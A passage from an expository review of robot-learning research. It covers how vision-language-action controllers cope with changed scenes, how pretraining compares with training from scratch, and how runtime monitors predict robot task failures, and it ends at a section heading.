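Some large visual changes are almost harmless. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested released controllers in them without further training. Changing the brightness of the lighting had little effect on the controller π0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute this to image augmentation, which randomly alters the brightness and colours of training images and works like domain randomisation for cameras.

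*LIBERO-Pro2.0* supports this finding. When it changed the lighting or exposure during a run, none of the five controllers it examined most closely lost more than 3 points. Their training had probably covered changes in lighting, even though these look major to a person comparing two photographs.

Other changes in *MolmoSpaces* look minor but had large effects. π0.5 succeeded less often as the arm's starting position moved away from the usual one in its training data. Covering its wrist camera reduced its success rate at picking up objects to 2%, and covering the other camera reduced it to 20%. The older π0 was sensitive to how instructions were worded. It came within 1% of π0.5 when the instructions used verbs common in π0's training data, but the gap was 14% with other phrasings. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, rewording the instructions also lowered π0's score by 17.5 points but did not lower π0.5's.

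Kim and colleagues also checked whether results from such simulations match those from physical robots. For picking up objects, they compared their results with 752 real trials from another project and found a correlation of 0.96 across controllers. For opening and closing drawers and doors, the correlation was also positive but less certain. Controllers that did better in simulation therefore tended to do better in reality, but this does not show that a given controller fails in the same scenes in both. The comparison also did not test whether a covered camera or an unusual starting position harms performance as much on a real arm as in simulation.

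### Trained controllers and program-writing agents

A comparison on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, makes it less likely that low scores in changed scenes only mean the scenes are too hard. The benchmark's randomised version varies features such as clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table height. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that FastWAM, after training on clean demonstrations, succeeded in 77.8% of runs in clean scenes but only 1.9% in randomised ones. This is consistent with FastWAM's collapse under degraded images in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

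Their own system, RoboScript, instead uses a general-purpose AI model whose weights never change. The model receives one demonstration of a task and controls the robot through program functions for grasping, placing and moving. During a learning phase, it writes more functions, practises in the simulator and records what it has learned as text. The text describes objects and steps, such as which part of a handle to grasp, and a checking program rejects any fixed coordinates.

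RoboScript's success rate averaged 83.4% across clean and randomised scenes, compared with 61.7% for the best trained controller. With one underlying model, it succeeded 83.6% of the time in clean scenes and 83.2% in randomised ones, although it had practised only in clean scenes. No trained controller kept more than 65.1% of its clean-scene success rate in randomised scenes.

RoboScript's developers ran the comparison themselves, and it favours RoboScript in several ways. RoboScript used one demonstration per task where the best trained controller used 50, but unlike the trained controllers, it also practised in the simulator and, after failures, received diagnoses based on exact scene data from the simulator. RoboScript also locates objects mainly from depth measurements, which a new background colour or a dimmer lamp barely affects. Its advantage may therefore come from the depth cameras,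 the practice or the underlying model's far larger pretraining, as well as from storing skills as text.

Fang and colleagues thus do not establish that program-writing agents are more robust when the data and sensors are equal. But their results show that a robot with depth cameras can complete most of the randomised tasks, so impossible scenes cannot be the main reason for FastWAM's 1.9% success rate.

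## Trials comparing controllers trained from scratch with pretrained ones

Most of the controllers that failed when simulated scenes were changed had been pretrained, so pretraining may reduce the problem but does not remove it. Few comparisons that change only the starting weights use physical robots, and those that do tend to use "from scratch" loosely.

### Which parts start from random weights

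A typical controller for a robot arm has a visual encoder that turns camera images into features, a language model that turns the instruction into features, and an action network that turns all these features into actions. Engineers can pretrain each part separately. Visual encoders usually learn from web images or video, and language models from text, but the action network needs recordings that include actions.

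Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute ran the largest comparison, testing a pretrained controller against baselines trained from scratch in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. All their controllers share one architecture, whose image and text encoders come from CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. The baselines therefore appear to have pretrained encoders too, with only their action-producing part starting from random weights. *LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists a controller called Qwen-RobotManip-scratch, which starts from a pretrained vision-language model. Here "scratch" means only that the controller had no earlier training on other robot data.

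These trials therefore mainly measure the effect of pretraining on robot data. A controller whose weights all started out random could do worse than the baselines, especially when the lighting or background changes, because its encoder would have learned only from the task's demonstrations.

### The Toyota trials

Barreiros and colleagues pretrained a diffusion controller on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 hours were their own recordings of 532 tasks, and the rest came from public collections. They then finetuned copies of the controller by continuing to train each one on demonstrations of a single task. For each task, they also trained a baseline from scratch on the same demonstrations. On the physical tasks, the baselines trained for 100,000 steps, while finetuning took 30,000, so a short training run did not put the baselines at a disadvantage.

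In the physical trials, the operator did not know which controller was running, and the order was random. To give every controller the same starting scene, the operator laid a picture of that scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Each controller had 50 physical runs per task and condition, and normally 200 simulated ones. In all, the study reports 1,800 physical runs and over 47,000 simulated ones.

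These numbers are unusually large for robotics, but with fewer runs it is harder to tell a real difference from chance. If two controllers succeed about half the time in 50 runs each, a difference of less than roughly 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs each, the threshold is about 10 points. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

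The simulated shifts changed the lighting and surroundings, the camera's position and lens, and the colours and textures of objects or the table. One group of scenes also had extra objects. On the physical robots, the researchers either moved the task to a robot station that did not appear in the task's demonstrations, or used new objects and added clutter. They chose shifts that were easy to set up. They avoided shifts that would make most runs fail, because such runs would not distinguish the controllers, so the results concern moderate shifts.

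In simulation, the researchers first used 16 tasks that were also in the pretraining data. The finetuned model was significantly better than the baseline on 3 of them under normal conditions and on 10 under shift. It was significantly worse on one task in each condition, and the remaining differences were not significant. Over all 16 tasks combined, it did better in both conditions, and its lead was larger under shift. Testing only under normal conditions would therefore have underestimated the benefit of pretraining.

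On the physical robots, the finetuned model was significantly better than the baseline on two of three tasks under normal conditions. It put a kiwi in the centre of the table in 82% of runs, compared with 44% for the baseline. It turned a mug the right way up in 88% of runs, compared with 84% for the baseline, a difference too small to detect with 50 runs. Under shift, it was significantly better in two of five combinations of task and shift and worse in none. Fifty runs can miss a moderate difference, and the finetuned model also did better when the researchers pooled the tasks, so these results do not show that the benefit is smaller on physical robots.

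The change of station was probably a smaller shift for the finetuned model than for the baseline. The pretraining recordings came from nine stations, so they could include other tasks performed at the new station, with its cameras and surroundings, while the baseline had no recordings from there. Pretraining can help by making an input more familiar, as well as by improving the controller's response to unfamiliar inputs. The new objects are a stricter test because the researchers looked for objects they believed were absent from all the pretraining data.

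### Tasks absent from the pretraining data

The study also included tasks that were not in the pretraining data. Three of these were fairly simple simulated tasks, and the finetuned model beat the baseline on two of them under normal conditions and on all three under distribution shift.

Ten harder tasks, five simulated and five physical, had many steps. In one, the robot had to core an apple, slice it, wipe the knife and put the knife back in its sheath. Complete successes were rare on many of these tasks, so the researchers also scored the share of steps the robot completed.

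| Condition | Tasks with more complete successes | Tasks with more steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, normal | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulated, normal | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulated, shifted | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The table counts the tasks on which the finetuned model was significantly better. Almost no run succeeded under shift with either controller, which is why the finetuned model's advantage in complete successes seems to shrink. Finishing four more steps out of ten is real progress, but in the apple-slicing task it still doesn't produce a sliced apple. The researchers did not report results from physical robots under shift for these tasks, so the evidence on new tasks in changed scenes is from simulation.

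### Faults that came from pretraining

Without finetuning, the pretrained model was no better than the baselines overall. It was indistinguishable from them in simulation, with or without a shift, and on physical robots with new objects. It did worse on physical robots in normal conditions and at new stations. It often carried out a different task from the one instructed, which Barreiros and colleagues attribute partly to its small language encoder. The robustness they report therefore applies to models that are pretrained and then finetuned on the task.

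In the simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the finetuned model did worse than the baseline, succeeding in 33.5% of runs compared with 68.5%. In 89 of the 200 runs, the robot never left its starting position. This was probably because some recorded demonstrations began with still frames, captured when the operator was slow or the control software was still loading. The researchers had removed these frames from the data for the baseline and for finetuning in simulation, but not from the pretraining data.

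When Barreiros and colleagues removed the still frames from the pretraining data as well, the finetuned controllers started promptly, but the pretrained model without finetuning chose the wrong task more often. They suggest that training on the still frames had taught the model to use the instruction, because the scene at the start of a run gives little indication of which task to do.

The model that froze in the ordinary cup scene did not freeze under shift. The shift improved its behaviour, as darkness did for the taxiing aircraft, and nobody could have predicted this from the demonstrations of the cup task. When a controller trained from scratch has a fault, engineers can at least search those demonstrations for the cause, whereas the cause of a pretrained controller's fault may lie in thousands of recordings of other tasks.

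The pauses also distorted the comparison between simulation and reality. On the kiwi task, the finetuned model succeeded in 9% of simulated runs and the baseline in 13.5%, but on the physical robot the rates were 82% and 44%. Simulated runs ended at a fixed time limit, whereas human operators waited longer. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the physical runs, the rates fell to 70% and 20%. The finetuned model still led, so the time limit explains only part of the difference between simulation and reality. The physical robot also had almost no pauses.

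After the trials, the researchers found an error in the pretraining. Researchers usually rescale robot data to a common range before training, but they had rescaled some recordings with constants from a different data source. They did not repeat the physical trials. In a smaller simulated test, correcting the error made little difference to the pretrained model's performance under normal conditions but improved it under distribution shift, significantly so on 4 of 16 tasks. The main results may therefore understate how much pretraining improves robustness.

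More seriously, the comparison does not account for variation between training runs. The statistical tests measure how reliably one trained network beat another, but not whether a second baseline, trained from another random seed, would have lost by the same margin. Differences between retrained networks can be much larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A lucky seed is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the pattern holds across many tasks, but it could explain the result on any single task.

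### Pretrained controllers and corrected failures

Finetuning on successful demonstrations alone can leave even a strong pretrained model fragile. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) finetuned π0.5 on 1,500 successful runs in a simulator. The model stacked one cube on another in 71.3% of runs on a tidy table, but in only 16.0% on a cluttered one. It lifted a peg upright in 70.7% of runs, but a cylinder in 14.7%. It succeeded at sorting unfamiliar fruit in 10.7% of runs.

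The researchers ran this controller, collected its failures, and used a motion-planning program to work out how to complete the task from each one. This works like DAgger, with a program in place of the human expert. After they added 1,000 corrected runs to the training data, success rose to 41.3% with cluttered cubes, 53.3% with the cylinder and 54.7% with the fruit.

Part of this gain may be due to the larger amount of data. To check, Zheng and colleagues compared training on 1,500 successful runs with training on a mixture of 750 successful runs and 750 corrected failures. On three familiar tasks, the mixture raised success from 71.3% to 74.0%, from 60.0% to 82.5% and from 39.3% to 46.0%. Corrected failures therefore helped more than the same number of extra successes, though the benefit was modest on two of these tasks. The researchers did not repeat this check on the changed tasks, where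 the full gains were largest.

The gains are much larger than those in *LIBERO-Recover*, where training on recovery examples added less than 5 points. That benchmark starts every run after a failure. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, runs start normally, so a controller can benefit from corrections by avoiding a failure or fixing a small error early.

They also used the uncorrected failures. A second action-producing network learned to reproduce the failed runs. At each step of the diffusion process, the method subtracts part of the failure network's noise prediction from the ordinary one:

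$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon_{\text{succ}}-\lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{fail}},\qquad \lambda=\alpha\bigl(1-\cos(\epsilon_{\text{succ}},\epsilon_{\text{fail}})\bigr)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. When the two predictions point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the failure network has no influence. This usually happens early in a run, since failed and successful attempts both begin by reaching for the object. When they point in opposite directions, $\lambda$ rises to $2\alpha$. (For π0.5, which uses a related method called flow matching, the predictions are velocities rather than noise.)

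With this addition, success on the three changed tasks rose further, to between 48.0% and 64.0%. On a physical arm that had to pick up a cube, it raised successes from 25 to 46 out of 50 runs with the same trained network. For one of the cube's five starting positions, successes rose from zero to eight out of ten. The physical test did not include new objects or clutter, so it is better evidence for the method than for a claim about unfamiliar inputs.

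Some of the faults resemble those in the Toyota trials. Of 424 sampled failures by the pretrained controller, missed grasps were the most common, but in 96 the robot attempted no action at all. Zheng and colleagues do not trace these cases to still frames in the recordings, and the cause may be different. Their study also has no controller trained from scratch on the changed tasks, so it cannot show whether π0.5 would have done even worse without pretraining.

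### Practice in simulation with physical demonstrations

Another way to fill gaps in a small set of demonstrations is to let the controller practise in simulation. Practice alone can make a controller forget how to act on real camera images. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, therefore combine two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{demo}}$$

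The first term of the training objective rewards success in simulation, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, penalises departures from the physical demonstrations. Before this stage, the controller learns from a mixture of physical and simulated demonstrations so that it succeeds often enough in simulation to receive some reward.

Two pretrained controllers were tested on a physical arm in four tasks: picking and placing objects, pushing a cube as instructed, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer. The table gives average success over these tasks in percent.

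| Training data for each task | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 physical demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| The same, with 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| Both, followed by reinforcement learning in simulation | 64.0 | 66.1 |

The low scores in the top row were measured under normal conditions. With physical demonstrations alone, π0.5 succeeded in 71.9% of runs at picking and placing but never pushed the cube correctly or opened the drawer. Large-scale pretraining did not make up for having only a few dozen demonstrations of a task that involves contact.

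Shi and colleagues also tested π0.5 on picking and placing with new kinds of object and unusual starting poses. All three controllers had fairly similar success rates in familiar conditions, but in these tests the success rate fell most for the controller trained only on physical demonstrations and least for the one that had practised in simulation.

Adding 1,000 copies of the demonstrations with altered appearance did not improve success under normal conditions, which was 67.2% with the copies, 71.9% without them and 81.3% with reinforcement learning. These figures come from one trained network per method and 64 runs each, so the first two are effectively equal. The altered copies showed the same movements in new colours and surroundings, whereas reinforcement learning exposed the controller to the results of its own mistakes.

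### La-JEPA and the value of a good encoder

Controllers with the most pretraining do not always perform best. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, Zheng and colleagues list success rates of 72.4% for a diffusion controller trained from scratch, 75.1% for the pretrained model Octo, 76.5% for OpenVLA and 96.9% for π0.5. On the tasks with varied objects, the controller trained from scratch outperformed both Octo and OpenVLA. These figures do not isolate the effect of pretraining because the designs differ, but they show that the gap between a pretrained controller and one trained from scratch can be smaller than the gap between two pretrained ones.

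Clémente and colleagues' controller, La-JEPA, provides stronger evidence. The part that produces actions starts from random weights and learns only from the target demonstrations. The visual encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, was pretrained on video, and the language model, FLAN-T5, was pretrained on text. During training, part of the network also predicts the visual features of the next 32 frames. The robot doesn't need these predictions, so the controller skips them after training.

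La-JEPA succeeded in 70 of 80 runs on four physical tasks, with 20 runs per task, and π0.5, which was extensively pretrained on robot data, succeeded in 69. La-JEPA did better at pushing a T-shaped block, and π0.5 did better at a long task with plates and cutlery. The totals are too close to rank the two, and the physical trials did not include deliberate shifts. But they show that, with enough demonstrations of a task, a controller can match a strong robot-pretrained model in familiar conditions even if its action-producing part was not pretrained.

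Clémente and colleagues tested controllers in unfamiliar conditions using the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. The next table compares four controllers that were not pretrained on other robot data. "Clean" training used about 50 demonstrations per task in ordinary scenes, and "full" training used about ten times as many, including ones in randomised scenes.

| Controller | Clean training, ordinary scenes | Clean training, randomised scenes | Full training, ordinary scenes | Full training, randomised scenes |
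|---|---|---|---|---|
| La-JEPA (medium size) | 86.2 | 35.4 | 92.6 | 91.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip-scratch | 71.6 | 22.6 | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Fast-WAM | 77.8 | 1.9 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Faster-WAM | 68.6 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 90.6 |

Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM build on a large pretrained video generator. With clean training, this barely helped them in randomised scenes. La-JEPA did far better there with less than a tenth as many weights. With full training, all four controllers did nearly as well in randomised scenes as in ordinary ones, and La-JEPA's lead over Fast-WAM disappeared.

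Much of La-JEPA's robustness comes from its pretrained V-JEPA features. V-JEPA learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, while a video generator's encoder learns to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the pixels. When the researchers replaced the V-JEPA encoder in their smallest model with one from a video generator, the success rate fell by 13.7 percentage points in ordinary scenes and by 28.4 points, to 4.7%, in randomised ones. Both encoders were pretrained, so the test shows that the kind of pretraining matters, but not how an encoder trained from scratch would do.

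Removing random changes to the colours and framing of training images also reduced success, by 15.1 points in randomised scenes but by at most 2.4 in familiar ones. Unlike the Toyota team, Clémente and colleagues measured how much success varied between training runs for this model. Over three seeds, it varied by 0.5 points in ordinary scenes and 2.2 in randomised ones, far too little to explain these losses.

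They also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes LIBERO's scenes in seven ways. Its software had added stray text, such as "light 1", to the instructions in 8,493 of 10,030 test cases. Correcting the instructions raised Fast-WAM's success rate by 19.3 points but barely changed the results of several other controllers. Some failures that seemed to come from changes in camera or lighting were therefore caused by the stray text, and comparisons based on the uncorrected benchmark exaggerate the weakness of some pretrained controllers.

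### Data breadth, data amount and starting weights

The RoboTwin results are the clearest evidence that broader training data helps. Full training added randomised scenes, and Fast-WAM's success rate in such scenes rose from 1.9% to 91.8%. Full training also added many more demonstrations, but quantity alone probably does not explain so large a rise, since Fast-WAM already handled ordinary scenes well without them. Broader data helps most when it includes the kind of change that the robot later meets. Clémente and colleagues note that the four controllers that beat La-JEPA after clean training had been pretrained on robot data that covered part of the randomised variation.

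In the Toyota trials, the finetuned model matched the baseline on the five difficult simulated tasks with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On a physical task in which the robot set out breakfast, the model beat a baseline trained on all 229 demonstrations after finetuning on 15% of them. Pretraining can therefore substitute for some task data, and Barreiros and colleagues suggest that with plenty of task data, less pretraining might suffice.

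They also varied the pretraining data, using a quarter, half or all of their own tasks, and then all of these plus the public collections. When they finetuned on 15% of the demonstrations, each addition of pretraining data improved the result. But each addition increased both hours and variety, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two, and they ran it only under normal conditions. The public collections included recordings from other kinds of robot arm, so the last addition also varied the robot's body. *H-Zero* examines this kind of variety for humanoid walking.

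Starting weights should matter most on inputs that the task data constrain least. In the formula for very wide networks, part of the starting function remains on inputs away from the training data, and this remainder is arbitrary if the starting weights are random. After pretraining, it reflects other tasks and scenes, which would explain why the finetuned Toyota model gained more under shift than in familiar conditions, and how a controller could pick up from pretraining a long pause that its own task demonstrations did not contain. Real controllers are far from infinitely wide, so this explanation is plausible but does not strictly follow from the formula.

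It is hard to separate the effect of pretrained weights from the effect of the data used to train them. In a cleaner test, researchers would train one controller from random weights on the pretraining and task data combined, and another on the pretraining data first and then the task data. They would also test both controllers under conditions they had confirmed were absent from both datasets. The Toyota trials with new objects come closest to meeting the second requirement, but their baseline was not trained on the other tasks. They show that pretraining on broad robot data helps, but not how much a controller trained from scratch would gain from the same data.

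## Trials of runtime failure warnings

Pretraining and broader data make failures rarer, but a robot in use will still encounter inputs that nobody prepared it for. Engineers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the controller as it runs and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. The alarm must come early enough to act on, and it must not interrupt too many runs that would have succeeded.

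### What the controller's own output can reveal

At 3 cm from the line, the line-following networks A and B output −3 and +3. A monitor that receives only a network's output cannot distinguish a response learned from nearby training data from an arbitrary one. A classifier's probabilities are not a reliable indicator either, since they can approach 1 far from the training data.

Diffusion controllers seem to give a monitor more information, because the monitor can run one many times on the same observation and measure how much the results vary, though the variation may only mean that there are several good options. Suppose a drone can pass a tree on either side. If half the sampled steering commands are −1 and half are +1, their variance is 1. If the commands were instead spread evenly between −1 and +1, their variance would be only about a third, even though many of them would steer the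 drone into the tree.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore measures entropy instead. Its monitor, FIPER, sorts the sampled actions into bins and calculates how widely they are spread over the bins. If $p_i$ is the share of samples in bin $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

With eight bins, the two clean options give an entropy of 1 bit and the even scatter gives 3 bits, so entropy ranks the two cases correctly. But entropy does not measure whether the controller has learned the right response. The arm in the cup experiment repeated a practised movement when its camera view was a picture of a cat, and a controller that always produces the same wrong movement has an entropy of zero.

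### Disagreement, distance and changes of plan

An ensemble alarm relies on disagreement between networks trained from different random seeds. The monitor gives all $K$ networks the same observation $o$, computes their average action $\bar\mu(o)$, and measures how far the individual actions are from it:

$$D(o)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\mu_k(o)-\bar\mu(o)\rVert^2$$

For networks A and B, $D$ is 0 throughout the recorded range and 9 at a distance of 3 cm, which is outside that range. The method depends on the networks differing outside the recorded range. Two copies of network B would agree everywhere, including where both steer away from the line.

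Other monitors measure how far an observation is from the training data, usually in the network's features. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, run all the training observations through the controller once and record the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of its last-layer features. For a new feature vector $f$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2=(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

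The covariance adjusts the distance for how much the features normally vary. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 in training, a difference of 3 adds 9 to $d^2$ for the first and only 0.09 for the second.

FIPER instead detects novelty by comparing the outputs of two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on familiar observations. This training doesn't determine how the second network responds to unfamiliar observations, so the two outputs tend to differ on them. FIPER uses the size of the difference as its novelty score.

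Monitors can also compare successive plans. A controller may predict 16 actions, carry out eight, and then predict 16 more. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same time steps, so a large difference means the controller has changed its plan. Seligmann and colleagues compare the planned gripper positions directly. They divide the difference by how far the arm is moving, because a one-centimetre error matters more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. They also average over time, because a single change of plan can be harmless.

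*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor, STAC, that instead samples many plans at each step, compares each set statistically with the previous one, and adds up the differences over the run. A controller that could go left or right at both steps then counts as consistent, even if two individual samples differ.

A more direct approach is to train a network to predict the outcome of a run from earlier runs labelled as successes or failures. SAFE, one of the best-known predictors of this kind, uses the controller's internal features. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the planned actions, so it does not need access to the controller's internals. The predictor in *ReAP* (2026) takes the upcoming action into account, and in one illustrated run it flagged an excessive gripper rotation that a detector of visible failure missed. All such predictors depend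 on which failures the researchers managed to collect.

### Setting the threshold

Each of these signals is a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Conformal prediction, the method that gave probabilistic limits on perception errors, can set the threshold using successful runs alone. Suppose an engineer records 50 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and wants false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs. Multiplying 51 (the 50 recorded runs plus the next one) by 0.9 gives 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores.

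If the next successful run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. The calculation uses one score per run because a monitor checks many moments in each run, and any of them could set off a false alarm.

The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the engineer might have recorded. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 3% and 19%. With fewer runs, the method cannot guarantee as low an average rate. With ten runs, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 in 11, which requires setting the threshold at the highest of the ten scores. A 5% limit needs at least 19 runs.

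As with perception errors, the guarantee covers only cases like those used for calibration, so moving the robot to a brighter room may raise the false-alarm rate. It also does not ensure that the monitor will detect any failures, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every false-alarm limit.

### Trials that combine two signals

FIPER raises an alarm only when its novelty score and its entropy score are both high over a short period. The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks and two physical ones. In the physical tasks, an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair to a table. The researchers created unfamiliar conditions by changing block sizes, twisting the rope or moving the chair's starting position. Each controller had learned a single task from demonstrations, so these trials are more relevant to controllers trained from scratch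 than most of the later trials are.

| FIPER setting | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, threshold without guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
| Both scores high, threshold with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, threshold with guarantee | 98% | 82% | 8% |

The figures are averages over the five tasks and over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%. The version the researchers recommend, in the first row, interrupts about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. In the second row, the flagged share exceeds even the 10% limit. Some of the successful runs took place in changed scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also trained the novelty detector on the runs they used to set the threshold, which they acknowledge the proof does not strictly allow.

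Agia also combines two monitors, but the system raises an alarm if either monitor does. One monitor, STAC, detects erratic behaviour. The other is a vision-language model that receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. This second monitor is necessary because a robot can fail while behaving consistently, for example by standing still. On simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone detected 44% of them and the combination detected 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

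Agia's physical test used ten successful and ten failed runs of the chair-pushing task. STAC detected eight of the failures and the video monitor detected nine. Together they detected all ten, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm. Because the test included only ten failures, the true combined detection rate could be as low as about 69%. STAC's threshold was set from ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a 5% limit on false alarms. The video model took 14 seconds on average to answer a query over the internet, so it is better suited to detecting a stalled robot than an imminent collision.

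FIPER's rule suits signals that each raise many false alarms, but Agia's works only if both monitors rarely raise them, because their false alarms add up.

### How early the alarms come

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared many of these monitors on the pretrained controller π0.5. Their own monitor estimates how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of $T$ steps, the share remaining at step $t$ is $1-t/T$, and the researchers fit a linear function of the controller's features to predict it. While the robot runs, the monitor compares this estimate $\hat\zeta$ with the share that should remain if the run has the average successful length $\bar T$:

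$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\bar T}\right)$$

A high score means the robot is behind schedule. The simulated test had 600 runs across six tasks, and half of the runs failed. The researchers set five monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate and measured how many failures each had detected as the runs went on.

| Monitor | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
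| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, a pretrained video model | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, finetuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

None of the five monitors detected more than 37% of failures by the halfway point. Some failures may not have begun by then, so not every undetected failure counts as a missed warning. Late detections can also make a monitor look better than it is. The progress probe's score rises with elapsed time even if its progress estimate stays the same. Once a run has lasted 1.5 times the average successful length, the score is at least 0.5 unless the estimate falls below zero. Part of what the probe detects at the end is therefore only that the robot is taking longer than usual, which a timer could also detect.

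Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found that a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly, because all 262 failures in their simulated data reached the time limit. They also tested a monitor that timed how long the gripper had been nearly motionless. Its AUROC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.979 over whole runs but fell to 0.637 when they compared only the early part of each task.

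### Disagreements between the trials

The monitors rank differently from one trial to the next. STAC did well in Agia's tests, but in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated comparison its AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. FIPER's developers report that STAC's score tends to rise when a controller chooses between several good options. Results also depend on the controller. On a physical task with blocks, Seligmann and colleagues scored monitors by the share of failures they caught and the share of their alarms that were right, with 1 as a perfect score. STAC scored 0.84 with π0.5 but only 0.35 with another pretrained controller, X-VLA. Their own monitor, which compares successive plans, scored 0.95 with π0.5 and 0.92 with X-VLA. They suspect that it does better because it considers only the plan the robot was following, not others it might have followed.

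The researchers' plan comparison worked best on tasks where a failing robot moved jerkily. Feature distance worked better when the robot kept repeating the same attempt or made a default movement unrelated to the scene. The researchers note that both methods can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Results on physical robots are also less certain than those in simulation. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 120 physical trials and report an average AUROC of 0.78 for the progress probe and 0.69 for a monitor that models the density of familiar features, but the scores they list for the six tasks average 0.72 and 0.76, which reverses the order. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a learned monitor scored 0.991 in simulation and 0.84 on a physical robot, with an error range of 0.64 to 1.00. The monitor had at most 14 failed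 runs per task to learn from. Operators had also stopped most failing runs about two seconds after the trouble began, so the recordings showed little of the failures.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly can still be poor at warning of failure. In one of Agia's simulated tasks, two mobile robots closed a box whose size differed from those in training, and they succeeded in 41% of runs. Three monitors that compared images with familiar ones flagged every run, successful or not. STAC flagged 99% of the failures and 7% of the successes.

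Bhardwaj and colleagues withheld three of their six simulated tasks from the monitors' training, although the controller had learned all six. The feature-density monitor's AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.634, because a task that is new to the monitor looks unfamiliar even when the controller can do it. The progress probe's AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.900.

Disagreement within an ensemble measures competence more directly than novelty does, because a strange background doesn't affect it if all the copies still choose the same action. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tested this with two trained copies of a controller, and its trials on physical robots added fruit or a pan to the background. The disagreement monitor left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% and 54% for two monitors that measured the novelty of observations. It requires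 a second round of training. Adding random noise to one network's weights instead took less computation, but it reduced the average of the detection rate and the unflagged share to 68%.

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister et al., 2018) presents a method for distinguishing unfamiliar details that affect a robot's collision predictions from those that don't. Given an unfamiliar image, a generative model produces several familiar images that could correspond to it, and the collision predictor runs on each. If only the colour of the sky is new, the generated images should contain the same obstacles, so the predictions should agree. If an unknown object blocks the path, the generated images may show different things there, making the predictions diverge. With simulated and real data, the method improved the trade-off between how long the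 robot could drive by itself and how many crashes it avoided. It still depends on the generative model to preserve the parts of the image that matter for predicting collisions.

*Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid et al., 2022) describes a network trained to predict failure from the robot's observations, rather than to detect novel inputs. The paper proves limits on the rates of both missed failures and false alarms. Conformal thresholds based on successful runs cannot limit both. The method requires training environments in which the controller fails as well as ones in which it succeeds. In tests on drone navigation and on grasping with a robot arm, the measured error rates were close to the proven limits. These limits apply only to new environments from the same distribution as the training environments, so they would cover a new room of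 a familiar kind but not a room full of smoke, unless the training included smoke.

### What the robot does after an alarm

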